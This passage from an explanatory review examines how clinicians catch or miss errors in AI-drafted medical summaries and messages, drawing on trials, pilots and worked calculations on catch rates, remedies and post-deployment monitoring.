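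Every message came with a draft, so the test can't show how many physicians would have made the same mistakes by themselves. A physician who didn't know the current vaccination advice might have given outdated advice anyway. It seems less likely that most primary care physicians would have missed the warning signs of ketoacidosis without a reassuring draft, but confirming this would require a group that wrote replies without drafts. The participants may also have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for an answer. With only 20 participants and four errors, the catch rates are rough estimates.

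Human review can work much better. *For the record* cites evidence that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One plausible reason is that a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, whereas the draft about the stomach bug made sense.

### NYU's test of hospital course summaries

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied how residents at NYU Langone Health edited AI text that had natural faults rather than planted errors. They also compared the AI text with text that physicians had written for the same patients.

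The study used 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. For each admission, Epic's tool wrote one hospital course summary and the patient's clinicians had written another. Ten residents read the patient's record for 10 minutes and then had 3 minutes to improve each summary, without knowing which one the tool had written. They aimed to make each summary complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations, meaning hallucinations and other erroneous entries.

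Residents changed an average of 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Eight senior hospital physicians, who also didn't know the source, then compared the edited versions, with two ratings per pair and 200 in total. They rated the AI versions more complete, but scores for conciseness, cohesion and overall quality didn't differ significantly.

The edited AI text did worse than the edited physician text on confabulations. The physician text was freer of them in 52 ratings (26.0%) and the AI text in 19 (9.5%), while the other 129 ratings were ties. Of the 52 ratings that favoured the physicians, 43 were "slightly better". Senior physicians attributed many of the AI confabulations to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. Nobody assessed how much harm the errors could have done.

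Small told Becker's Hospital Review, in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, that AI can convince clinicians that its text is correct. The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. The senior physicians rated only the edited versions, so the number of confabulations before editing is unknown, as is the share that residents caught. Residents may have checked the AI text less thoroughly, or they may have caught the same share of a larger number of errors. The time limit may also have led them to leave in more errors.

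The tool also used old models, the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could not take in a whole hospital stay at once. So it condensed each note, combined the results into daily summaries and summarized how each day differed from the last. Small and colleagues report that this frequently put events in the wrong order, and that newer models don't need the workaround. The number of confabulations is therefore a poor guide to how many current tools would produce.

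### What edit distance measures

The NYU percentages are normalized edit distances. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Small and colleagues divided it by the length of the longer version:

normalized edit distance = number of character edits / characters in the longer version

Changing "On apixaban" to "Off apixaban" takes two edits: replace the n with an f and add another f. The longer version has 12 characters, so the normalized distance is 2 / 12, or about 17%. In a summary of 1,500 characters, the same correction would give 2 / 1,501, or about 0.1%. If Dr Amin instead changed 450 characters in the opening paragraph to suit her style, the distance would be about 30%, even if she left in the false statement about apixaban.

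Dividing edits by text length also lowers the percentage for the AI summaries relative to the physicians', because the AI summaries were longer, averaging 282 words against 226. Residents made an average of 617 character edits to the AI summaries and 782 to the physicians', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Small and colleagues also used a language model to estimate how much the meaning of each text had changed. The change was 2.4% for AI text and 4.9% for physicians' text. This measure is less sensitive to rewording, but it describes the whole document, so changing "on" to "off" may still barely affect it.

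A low edit distance can mean that the draft was good or that the clinician didn't check it. Suppose Dr Amin makes no changes to two summaries, one correct and one that wrongly states that Mrs Hale takes apixaban. Her edit distance is zero for both. In the NYU study, the AI text needed fewer edits and was more complete, which suggests better drafts, but more confabulations also remained in it, which suggests gaps in checking. Edit rates in live use are ambiguous in the same way, and researchers can resolve the ambiguity only if they know which errors the drafts contained.

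### Long sessions and rare errors

Vigilance decrement is a decline in detection the longer a person watches, as in the experiments that Bainbridge cited. In the low-prevalence effect, people searching images miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, such as weapons in luggage X-rays, than when they are common. People also tend to give up each search sooner when targets are rare.

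Biro and colleagues suggested that their result might be explained by vigilance decrement, because most of the drafts were sound. That reasoning concerns how often errors occurred, so it fits automation complacency or the low-prevalence effect better. To detect a decrement, researchers would have to place the same errors early in the session for some physicians and late for others, then compare the catch rates.

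Errors weren't especially rare in that test either, since four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. If the low-prevalence effect applies to text, physicians would catch an even smaller share of errors at a realistic error rate of a few per cent. Only a direct test could confirm this. At an error rate of 2%, a physician would have to review 200 drafts to see four faulty ones, which would take 6 hours 40 minutes at two minutes per draft.

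The laboratory figures can't be assumed to hold for clinical notes. Signals in vigilance experiments appear only briefly, while a summary stays on the screen and the doctor reads it at her own pace. She also stops to see patients. People searching luggage know what a weapon looks like, but errors in a summary can take many forms, and recognizing one may require medical knowledge or another document. Fatigue probably matters less for a doctor who reads one summary every 15 minutes than for a person who watches a screen without a break.

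The effect of errors being rare is more likely to carry over from the laboratory to the clinic, because rarity affects what a reader expects to find. A doctor may use her tool for months without noticing a serious error, which is much longer than any laboratory session lasts. But she has more at stake than a volunteer, and she can check more carefully for patients at higher risk, such as Mrs Hale.

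### Separating detection from caution

A clinician can raise her catch rate by getting better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones or by becoming more suspicious of every draft. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that every draft arouses some suspicion and that the reader flags a draft when her suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty drafts arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound drafts arouse more than some faulty ones.

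Suppose clinicians flag 30% of faulty drafts and 5% of sound ones. The function *z* converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve, so z(30%) is −0.524 and z(5%) is −1.645. The measure of discrimination, called d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between them:

d′ = z(faulty drafts flagged) − z(sound drafts flagged) = −0.524 + 1.645 = 1.12

The criterion measures how cautious clinicians are about flagging:

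criterion = −½ × [z(faulty drafts flagged) + z(sound drafts flagged)] = −½ × (−2.169) = 1.08

A d′ of 1.12 means that clinicians' suspicion is, on average, 1.12 standard deviations higher for faulty drafts than for sound ones. If d′ were zero, they would flag both equally often. A criterion of 1.08 means that their threshold for flagging a draft is 1.08 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two averages, so these clinicians need a lot of evidence before they flag anything.

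Suppose another group flags 50% of faulty drafts and 13% of sound ones. Their catch rate is much higher, but their d′ is still about 1.12. Only their criterion differs, at about 0.56, which means they flag drafts more readily but are no better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones.

The low-prevalence effect may work mainly through the criterion. If 5% of drafts contain errors and a clinician considers a false alarm as bad as a missed error, her best criterion at a d′ of 1.12 is 2.63, and she would flag only about 2% of faulty drafts. If she considers a missed error 20 times as bad, her best criterion is about −0.05, and she would flag 73% of faulty drafts but also 30% of sound ones. A low catch rate can therefore result from misjudging the relative harm of missed errors and false alarms, as well as from inattention.

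False alarms easily outnumber correct flags when errors are rare. Among 1,000 drafts with a 5% error rate, the first group would flag 15 of the 50 faulty drafts and about 48 of the 950 sound ones, so only about a quarter of their flags would be right. Each false alarm takes time and might lead them to think that checking is pointless.

These calculations assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of draft, which may be wrong if some errors are obvious and others invisible. In a small sample, a physician may also catch no faulty drafts, which makes the calculation impossible because z(0%) is minus infinity. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the number of drafts, so catching none of four becomes 0.5 / 5 = 10%. Even with this correction, four drafts provide very little information about one physician.

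### How many errors get through

A simple formula combines the model's error rate with the reviewer's catch rate:

errors that get through = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

A more accurate model can leave fewer errors after review even if clinicians catch a smaller share of them. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error and clinicians catch 30% of those errors. Then 5% × 0.7 = 3.5% of drafts still contain an error after review. If a new model reduces the error rate to 2%, but clinicians check less and catch only 20%, the share falls to 2% × 0.8 = 1.6%. In a clinic that uses 200 summaries a day, the number of faulty summaries falls from 7 to about 3.

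A falling catch rate therefore does not by itself show that a tool has become less safe. In this example, the new model would be an improvement even if nobody checked its output, because its 2% error rate is lower than the 3.5% rate of missed errors before. But this comparison assumes that the errors are equally serious. If the errors that remain with the new model do three times as much harm on average, the expected harm is 1.6 × 3 = 4.8 units per 100 drafts, compared with 3.5 before. Researchers should therefore calculate the rate of missed errors separately for serious errors, using a catch rate measured on errors of that severity.

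### Why missing content is harder to catch

Unlike a false statement, an omission gives the reader nothing to doubt. If the summary doesn't mention apixaban, Dr Amin has to think to ask about it herself.

*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) analyses a similar problem in web search, where generated answers quoted correct information but left out the context needed to interpret it. Nothing on the results page indicated that anything was missing. Searchers could discover the omission only if they were curious enough to follow the link and then noticed that the missing text changed the meaning.

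*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on clinicians. Three clinicians were told to compare AI summaries with their sources and highlight important content that was missing. In the 38 reviews they did without a detection tool, they found an average of 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review. Clinicians in an ordinary clinic have less time and are not told that something is missing.

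The 50.4% reflects judgement as well as attention, because people disagree about what a summary should contain. A language model listed the omissions, using a human-written summary as a guide, and the clinicians may have seen some of the missing sentences and judged them unimportant. The study shows that missing content is hard to find, but it gives no matching catch rate for false statements, so it doesn't show whether omissions are harder to find than false statements.

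In a rough comparison from the radiology test by Shen and colleagues, residents found 25% and 50% of the omissions, compared with 51.6% and 53.1% of all planted errors. But they also found only 33% of a mixed group of other errors, such as wrong dates and units. Students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues were also much less likely to look up an unsafe medicine when the software failed to flag it.

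In the messaging test, by contrast, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, according to Fox and colleagues. But the test included only four errors, so it could have detected only a large difference. The omissions were also easier to notice than those in a chart summary, because the patient's message was on the screen. A physician who read about the child's symptoms could recognize ketoacidosis from her training, whatever the draft left out, but Dr Amin can't work out from her training that a hospital stopped Mrs Hale's apixaban.

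AI checkers are worse at detecting missing content than added or altered content. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs in which a language model scored a faulty note and a sound version of the same note. The checkers gave the faulty note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50–63% when something was missing (chance would be 50%). They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the better of two methods flagged only 36.9% of notes with missing content, and it also flagged 6.2% of sound notes.

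Fox and colleagues think this weakness may be specific to machines, because the physicians in the messaging test didn't share it. There is too little evidence on people to be sure. Clinicians probably find missing content harder to catch when they don't know the patient and can't see the source, and easier when the source is on the screen and they know from training what to expect.

A better test would use the same fact for both kinds of error. Researchers could randomly give some doctors a summary stating that Mrs Hale takes apixaban, others a summary that leaves the drug out, and the rest a correct one. They could also vary whether the hospital's discharge summary appears beside the text, to find out how much of the difference comes from the type of error and how much from having to open another document.

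## Testing ways to reduce over-reliance

Opening another document takes time, and a clinician may reasonably skip it if she expects to find nothing wrong. If that is why people accept wrong AI output, they should accept less of it when checking is easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in five experiments with 731 online participants.

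### Making checks cheaper

Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

Highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance (the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted) in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which took a lot of effort to solve by hand. When the researchers described the route in words instead ("left, left, up, right"), people did no better than with the suggestion alone. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

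In another version, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who used this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Each person saw three wrong suggestions, so they made only 45 decisions in total. By the rule of three, the true rate of accepting wrong suggestions could still be about 7%, or higher because decisions by the same person are similar.

The experiments support the view that over-reliance depends on how much effort checking takes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a benefit in medium mazes and did not find one. A maze is an unusually favourable case because the highlighted route contains everything a person needs to judge the answer. If a summary omits that Mrs Hale's apixaban was stopped, nothing in it shows Dr Amin the omission. The participants were lay people with a few cents at stake, so the results can't show how quick a check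 must be before a busy doctor will make it.

### Links to the source

Source links are the most direct way to make a summary easier to check. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, researchers built them into summaries for patients admitted with heart failure. They first listed what such a summary should cover, such as the patient's heart procedures and diuretic dose. A language model searched earlier discharge summaries and clinic notes for each item and extracted what it found. A model then turned the extracts into readable text. The system kept track of which note each extract came from, so it could cite the note's type and date.

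Eight physicians each answered 19 questions about eight patients, using the record alone for some patients and the record plus a summary for others. They took an average of 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Accuracy was 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it. The figures in the paper's abstract favor the summary, 88.0% to 86.4%, but they compare questions that physicians answered from the summary with questions they answered from the record. Physicians chose where to look, so they may have used the summary for the easier questions.

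When physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. Those who used it more also finished faster, which could mean that the summary saved them work or that they checked less. The pilot compared having a summary with not having one, so it doesn't show what the links contributed. Physicians valued the links but found them inconvenient because the references were at the bottom of the summary, and they asked to see the source by hovering over a statement. Neither the pilot nor the Scout trial, which also used linked answers, measured how many planted errors the links helped people catch.

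A link exposes a false statement only if several things happen:

chance of a catch = chance of opening the link × chance that the passage reveals the error × chance that the reader notices

Suppose clinicians open 20% of links, 70% of the linked passages reveal the error, and clinicians notice it 90% of the time. They would then catch 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 13% of false statements. If showing the passage on hover raised the share of links opened to 60%, they would catch 38%.

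Better access to the source passage doesn't help if the passage seems to support the error. In the dermatology test by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who thought a citation supported a wrong answer usually abandoned their own correct one. To keep outdated notes, such as Mrs Hale's January clinic note, from seeming to support an error, the system would need to link to the latest mention of a drug.

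The list of required items may help more with missing content than the links do. If it included "anticoagulant, and any recent change", the model would have to search for that information, and Dr Amin could question an empty entry. The list only helps with items that someone thought to include.

### Explanations

An explanation of what led an AI to its answer may help users notice bad reasoning. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions without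 them.

Compared with working without AI, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model and its explanations, and 11.3 points less accurate with predictions from a systematically biased model. Explanations did not prevent the harm from the biased model. Based on these two figures, the gains and losses would cancel out if 28% of predictions were biased (4.4 / 15.7).

The explanations highlighted parts of the patient's image. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations clearly showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this would have known the prediction was suspect but would still have had to work out the diagnosis herself. This fits the account that people over-rely on AI because checking it takes effort.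 Some clinicians may also not have understood what the highlighting meant.

Other medical studies have found little added benefit from explanations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. AI advice with an explanation did not change their prescriptions more than advice alone, and the doctors' views of how useful the explanations were did not match how much the explanations influenced them. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only 15.7% of its studies as having a low risk of bias.

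Language models can write explanations that sound like a colleague's reasoning, which may increase over-reliance. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a study in which such explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained substantial errors. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may justify an answer after the fact without describing how the model reached it. The original passage is therefore probably more useful for checking a statement in a summary than the model's reasons for including it.

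### Deciding first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In one version, they had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison versions showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

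The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals. For those meals, the results were:

| Version | Followed the wrong suggestion | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on these meals than they did without AI. Across all meals, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as with immediate suggestions (56%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it:

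(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72

Forcing therefore seems to have made people reject some good advice as well as bad. It would be more useful where following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people least liked the designs that best protected them from over-reliance. But the evidence for dislike is weaker than this suggests, because average trust and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly between forcing and immediate suggestions. Participants who liked or trusted the system more tended to perform worse when the AI was wrong.

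In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether 70 US physicians did better on written cases when they saw an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers. Once both had analysed a case, the AI, a customized version of GPT-4, compared the two analyses and pointed out disagreements. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first finished with 82%. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

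Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may still protect physicians against its errors. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so deferring to it usually helped, and the researchers did not plant errors to test which order helped physicians resist bad advice. Physicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first, but this difference was not significant either.

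Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's second opinion was not independent of the physician's. Across 58 cases, the AI's own list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, but in only 3% when the AI had. The AI appears to have anchored on the diagnoses that physicians had entered into the system. It could therefore seem to confirm a physician's wrong diagnosis by repeating it. Designers could avoid this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

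In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), German general practice trainees said they already form their own ideas before using a language model as a cross-check. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The interviews are evidence of what the trainees intend to do, which may differ from what they do at the end of a long clinic.

Dr Amin can't form a view of a chart she hasn't read, but before opening the summary she could write down what she needs to know, such as which medicines changed during Mrs Hale's last hospital stay. If the summary didn't include this, she would have a reason to open the discharge summary. Researchers could test this approach by deliberately leaving information out of summaries. Even a 30-second pause for each of 20 patients would take ten minutes a day. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing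 Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much disruption can increase cognitive load, which summaries are meant to reduce.

### Marking doubtful text

A warning that appears only when the AI is likely to be wrong should let clinicians check less often without missing more errors. In the meal experiment, one comparison version showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but people did no better than with an explanation alone.

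*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a better result from a trial of 72 physicians with training in AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Some physicians also saw two cues. The first was general and gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, calculated by averaging ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

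This trial is better evidence about summary tools than the meal experiment, because the users were physicians and the errors were in text from a recent language model. If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. But the physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the general accuracy figure. The light also rated each recommendation as a whole rather than marking particular sentences.

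Highlighting individual sentences might make readers treat the rest of the text as approved. The closest evidence is the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which a false warning about one medicine made students much less likely to look up another that was unsafe. Suppose a summary tool highlights a doubtful blood pressure reading for Mrs Hale but can't highlight her apixaban, because the summary omits it. Dr Amin checks the reading, finds that it is correct and moves on, more confident than before in the incomplete summary.

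To measure this effect, researchers would need to plant errors in both highlighted and plain text and report the catch rates separately, because the overall rate could rise while readers miss more of the errors that the tool failed to mark. They would also need a comparison group that sees the same summaries without highlighting.

### A second model as checker

A second model can compare every draft with the whole record, which no clinician has time to do. But the checkers that Fox and colleagues tested were weak at detecting missing content.

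Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries omit something serious, and clinicians without a checker notice 20 of these omissions. A checker as good as the better of the two methods, which flagged 36.9% of notes with missing content and 6.2% of sound notes, would flag about 18 of the 50 faulty summaries and 59 of the 950 sound ones. If clinicians confirmed 90% of the correct flags, they would catch about 17 omissions. To match the original 20, they would have to find 3 or 4 of the 32 unflagged omissions themselves, or about 11%, compared with the 40% they found without the checker. The checker would therefore help unless clinicians nearly stopped looking at unflagged summaries, but the prescribing experiment suggests that they might check those much less.

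Readers would also learn little from the absence of a flag. About 3.4% of the summaries the checker passed would still have a serious omission, compared with 5% of all summaries, and a green tick would probably reassure readers more than this difference justifies.

Language models used as checkers can also be over-reliant. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models computer code to inspect, along with notes from an analysis program. The models accepted false assurances that the code was safe more readily than false alarms. Telling them to be sceptical did not reliably help. Verifying each claim separately and showing the model which claims had failed raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not significant. A medical checker might do better if it compared each statement with the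 record separately, though this would require more computing and might take longer. It would still need a separate search for missing content, because an omitted fact leaves no statement to verify.

### Training and warnings

Training is meant to teach clinicians when a tool is likely to fail, while a warning reminds them to check its output. To test whether training works, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to receive it or not, then give both groups the same faulty output. Most studies of AI training have had no untrained group. For example, all participants in the trial in Pakistan and in the teaching exercise by Hayden and colleagues had some instruction in AI. In the exercise, this was an introductory lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations.

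*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compares two levels of radiology training. Among 20 residents who assessed written breast-imaging cases, those with more training were far less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). If the less experienced residents had a 50% chance of being misled, that ratio would imply a chance of about 8% for the others. Such a large effect from 20 people needs confirmation. The result suggests that medical knowledge helps people recognize bad advice, as it seemed to in the mammography experiment, but it doesn't show that a course on AI would do the same.

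*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that diagnostic AI may help more when clinicians also receive AI training. That idea comes from comparing studies that also differed in their tools and participants. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research on diagnosis in which prompting people at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about bias beforehand.

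Warnings are easier to add, but the evidence for them is discouraging. In the prescribing experiment, most students told to double-check every time still missed the unsafe medicine when the software missed it. A general warning doesn't make checking quicker or identify which of the day's summaries need it.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence in clinicians | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source links | An eight-physician pilot found no significant change in speed or accuracy and did not test the links separately | Time to open and read each passage, and more if the reader has to scroll |
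| Explanations | They did not prevent the 11.3-point loss of accuracy from biased predictions | Extra reading, and a risk of making wrong answers more persuasive |
| Deciding first | 70 physicians did no better overall than when they saw the AI first, in a trial without planted errors | About a minute more per case, though this could be chance; lay users also rejected some good advice |
| Marking doubtful output | 72 physicians scored 7.6 points higher with a traffic light and an accuracy figure | Extra model ratings for each output, and possibly less checking of unmarked text |
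| A second model as checker | The traffic-light trial used ratings from other models, but did not test a checker on summaries | False alarms to investigate, extra computing and possibly less human checking |
| Training and warnings | Flawed advice still misled trained physicians, but the trial had no untrained group | 20 hours per physician for the course in Pakistan; almost nothing for a warning |

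## Monitoring a summary tool after it goes live

A trial's results may not last once a tool is in routine use. Clinicians tend to check less after months of reliable output, vendors update the model, and the users come to include people who didn't volunteer to try it. Sometimes a hospital replaces the tool altogether. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that researchers there tested their own discharge-summary tool for ten weeks in 2025, and doctors used it for another six months. In April 2026 Stanford replaced it with a similar tool from its record-software vendor. The pilot's safety results don't automatically apply to the replacement.

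Evidence that checking declines in live use is thinner than laboratory research might suggest. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) analysed editing by 1,295 clinicians at a Swedish healthcare provider. Their median editing time was 84.0 seconds per edited note in the first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards. The share of notes with no recorded edits hardly changed, from 42.4% to 41.2%. But clinicians can edit as much as before while checking less, and those who stopped using the scribe contributed few of the later notes. Some of the researchers worked for the scribe's maker, although the analyst did not.

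### Stanford's discharge-summary pilot

François Grolleau and colleagues published the Stanford pilot in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. Each night their tool, MedAgentBrief, ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on patients' admission and progress notes. It drafted a hospital course summary, refined it, checked it for hallucinations and linked each statement to its source note. Eleven hospitalists (doctors who specialize in hospital care) received the drafts by email and could use, edit or ignore them. They used AI text for 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

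Physicians rated 100 drafts for the harm each could do if left unedited. They saw no potential for harm in 88, a potential for mild harm in 11 and likely moderate harm in one. (Stanford's news release gives 21 for mild harm, but that would bring the total to 110.) They reported missing content in 25 drafts, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two.

According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), many of the missing items were events after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. A better model would still miss them unless it also ran later or had access to more of the record.

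The draft rated as likely to cause moderate harm described a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the nine-day treatment was complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. The next doctor could have thought that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers judged that the draft posed no risk, so clinicians who know the facts can still disagree about severity.

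The feedback also came mostly from drafts that physicians had used. They left 43% of the final drafts unused, but only 12 of the 100 drafts they rated were unused ones. If they tended to reject the worst drafts, the ratings understate how often the tool made errors.

Ten physicians completed surveys before and after the pilot. Their average work-exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, below the usual cutoff of 1.33 for clinically significant burnout. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that exhaustion rose for two of the ten and cognitive load for three. With ten people and no control group, the pilot can't show that the tool caused the average improvement.

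Grolleau and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to "cognitive offloading", but their direct measure of workload provides little support for this. The average NASA-TLX score fell only from 57.5 to 52.3, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Physicians also believed they had saved much more time than the logs showed. Nearly a third estimated savings of more than 15 minutes per summary, but the median time logged per summary before the pilot was only 10.7 minutes. It fell to 7.8 minutes during the pilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of the saving may not appear in the logs, because they covered only time spent in the discharge summary and not time spent reading the chart to prepare it. April Liang, one of the researchers, estimates that a discharge summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes.

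### Errors that the reviewing physician misses

Physicians can report only the errors they notice. Liang recalls a draft that mentioned a patient's anaemia, which she had not been fully aware of. If the draft had left it out, she might not have reported the omission, and the pilot would then have counted the draft as complete.

The number of reported errors therefore depends on the reviewers as well as on the tool:

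reported error rate = true error rate × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose 40% of drafts lack something important, physicians notice 70% of these gaps, and they report 90% of the gaps they notice. They would then report gaps in 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 25% of drafts. A year later the drafts are no better, but physicians notice only 35% of the gaps and report half of those. They now report gaps in 7% of drafts, and a hospital that relied on this rate would conclude that the tool had improved.

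In *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, Griot et al. found that users of an AI assistant sent less feedback in routine use than during its pilot. The paper recommends adding automated monitoring.

A second, independent reviewer makes it possible to estimate how many errors nobody found. Suppose physicians report 25 errors in a set of drafts, an auditor who hasn't seen their reports finds 30, and 15 errors are on both lists. The physicians caught half of the auditor's errors. If they also caught half of all errors, the total is 25 / 0.5 = 50. The two lists contain 40 distinct errors, so neither the physicians nor the auditor found about 10. The estimate is too low if the same errors are hard for both to find, as is likely with missing content.

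### What to monitor

The easiest indicator to collect is the share of drafts that clinicians sign without edits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) measured it during a two-month scribe pilot at UC Davis Health. Physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. In a separate set of 356 drafts, 5.3% had errors with a potential for serious harm. If unedited drafts contained such errors just as often, about 0.8% of all notes would have been signed with one, or roughly 60 of the 7,545 notes in the pilot. The real number is probably lower, since physicians are more likely to leave a draft alone when it is good.

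Hospital averages can hide large differences between clinicians. At UC Davis, physicians' average edits ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words in their drafts. Comparing each clinician with their own earlier behaviour is more informative than ranking them against colleagues, because specialties and writing styles differ. Taylor and colleagues also recommend tracking heavily edited notes. A sudden rise in their number may mean an update has made the drafts worse.

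A lack of recorded edits doesn't always mean a clinician accepted the draft. Sanmark and colleagues had 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, and follow-up with users suggested that clinicians put some into the record unchanged, edited others later in the record software, and abandoned others and started again. Hospitals can tell these cases apart by comparing each draft with the signed note. They should also expect the indicator to become less useful once clinicians know about it, since changing a comma is enough to make a note count as edited.

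Review time is more useful when compared with the length of the text. People read at about 240 words a minute, so a 280-word summary takes about 70 seconds. If Dr Amin signs it after 15 seconds, she can't have read it all in that time, though she may have read the draft earlier on another screen. Two minutes is long enough to read it carefully, but she may have spent part of that time on something else, such as a phone call. The Swedish scribe enforces a minimum review period before a clinician can transfer a note to the record, which prevents instant approval but doesn't ensure that they read it.

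A hospital can also use the logs to see how often clinicians open the source notes. It can compare high-risk patients with low-risk ones, but not faulty summaries with sound ones, because in live use nobody knows in advance which summaries are faulty. Clinicians who check selectively should open more sources for recently discharged patients like Mrs Hale than for healthy people with a cough. This comparison can mislead, because doctors also have other reasons to open old notes when a patient's history is complicated.

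### Auditing signed notes

Only an audit measures the errors that remain after review. Each month, someone other than the signing clinician compares a random sample of signed notes with their sources. Checking the AI drafts of those notes as well gives the clinicians' catch rate in ordinary work, without planted errors. If auditors find 20 serious errors in the drafts and 8 of them remain in the signed notes, clinicians caught 60%.

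*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a small audit of this kind, using 50 drafts that six physicians had each worked from in a study. One draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five physicians removed the false statement, but the least experienced one left it in. The audit also found six omissions. Of 36 notes that the same physicians had written by hand, 21 lacked the same item. Without that comparison, the omissions would have looked specific to AI.

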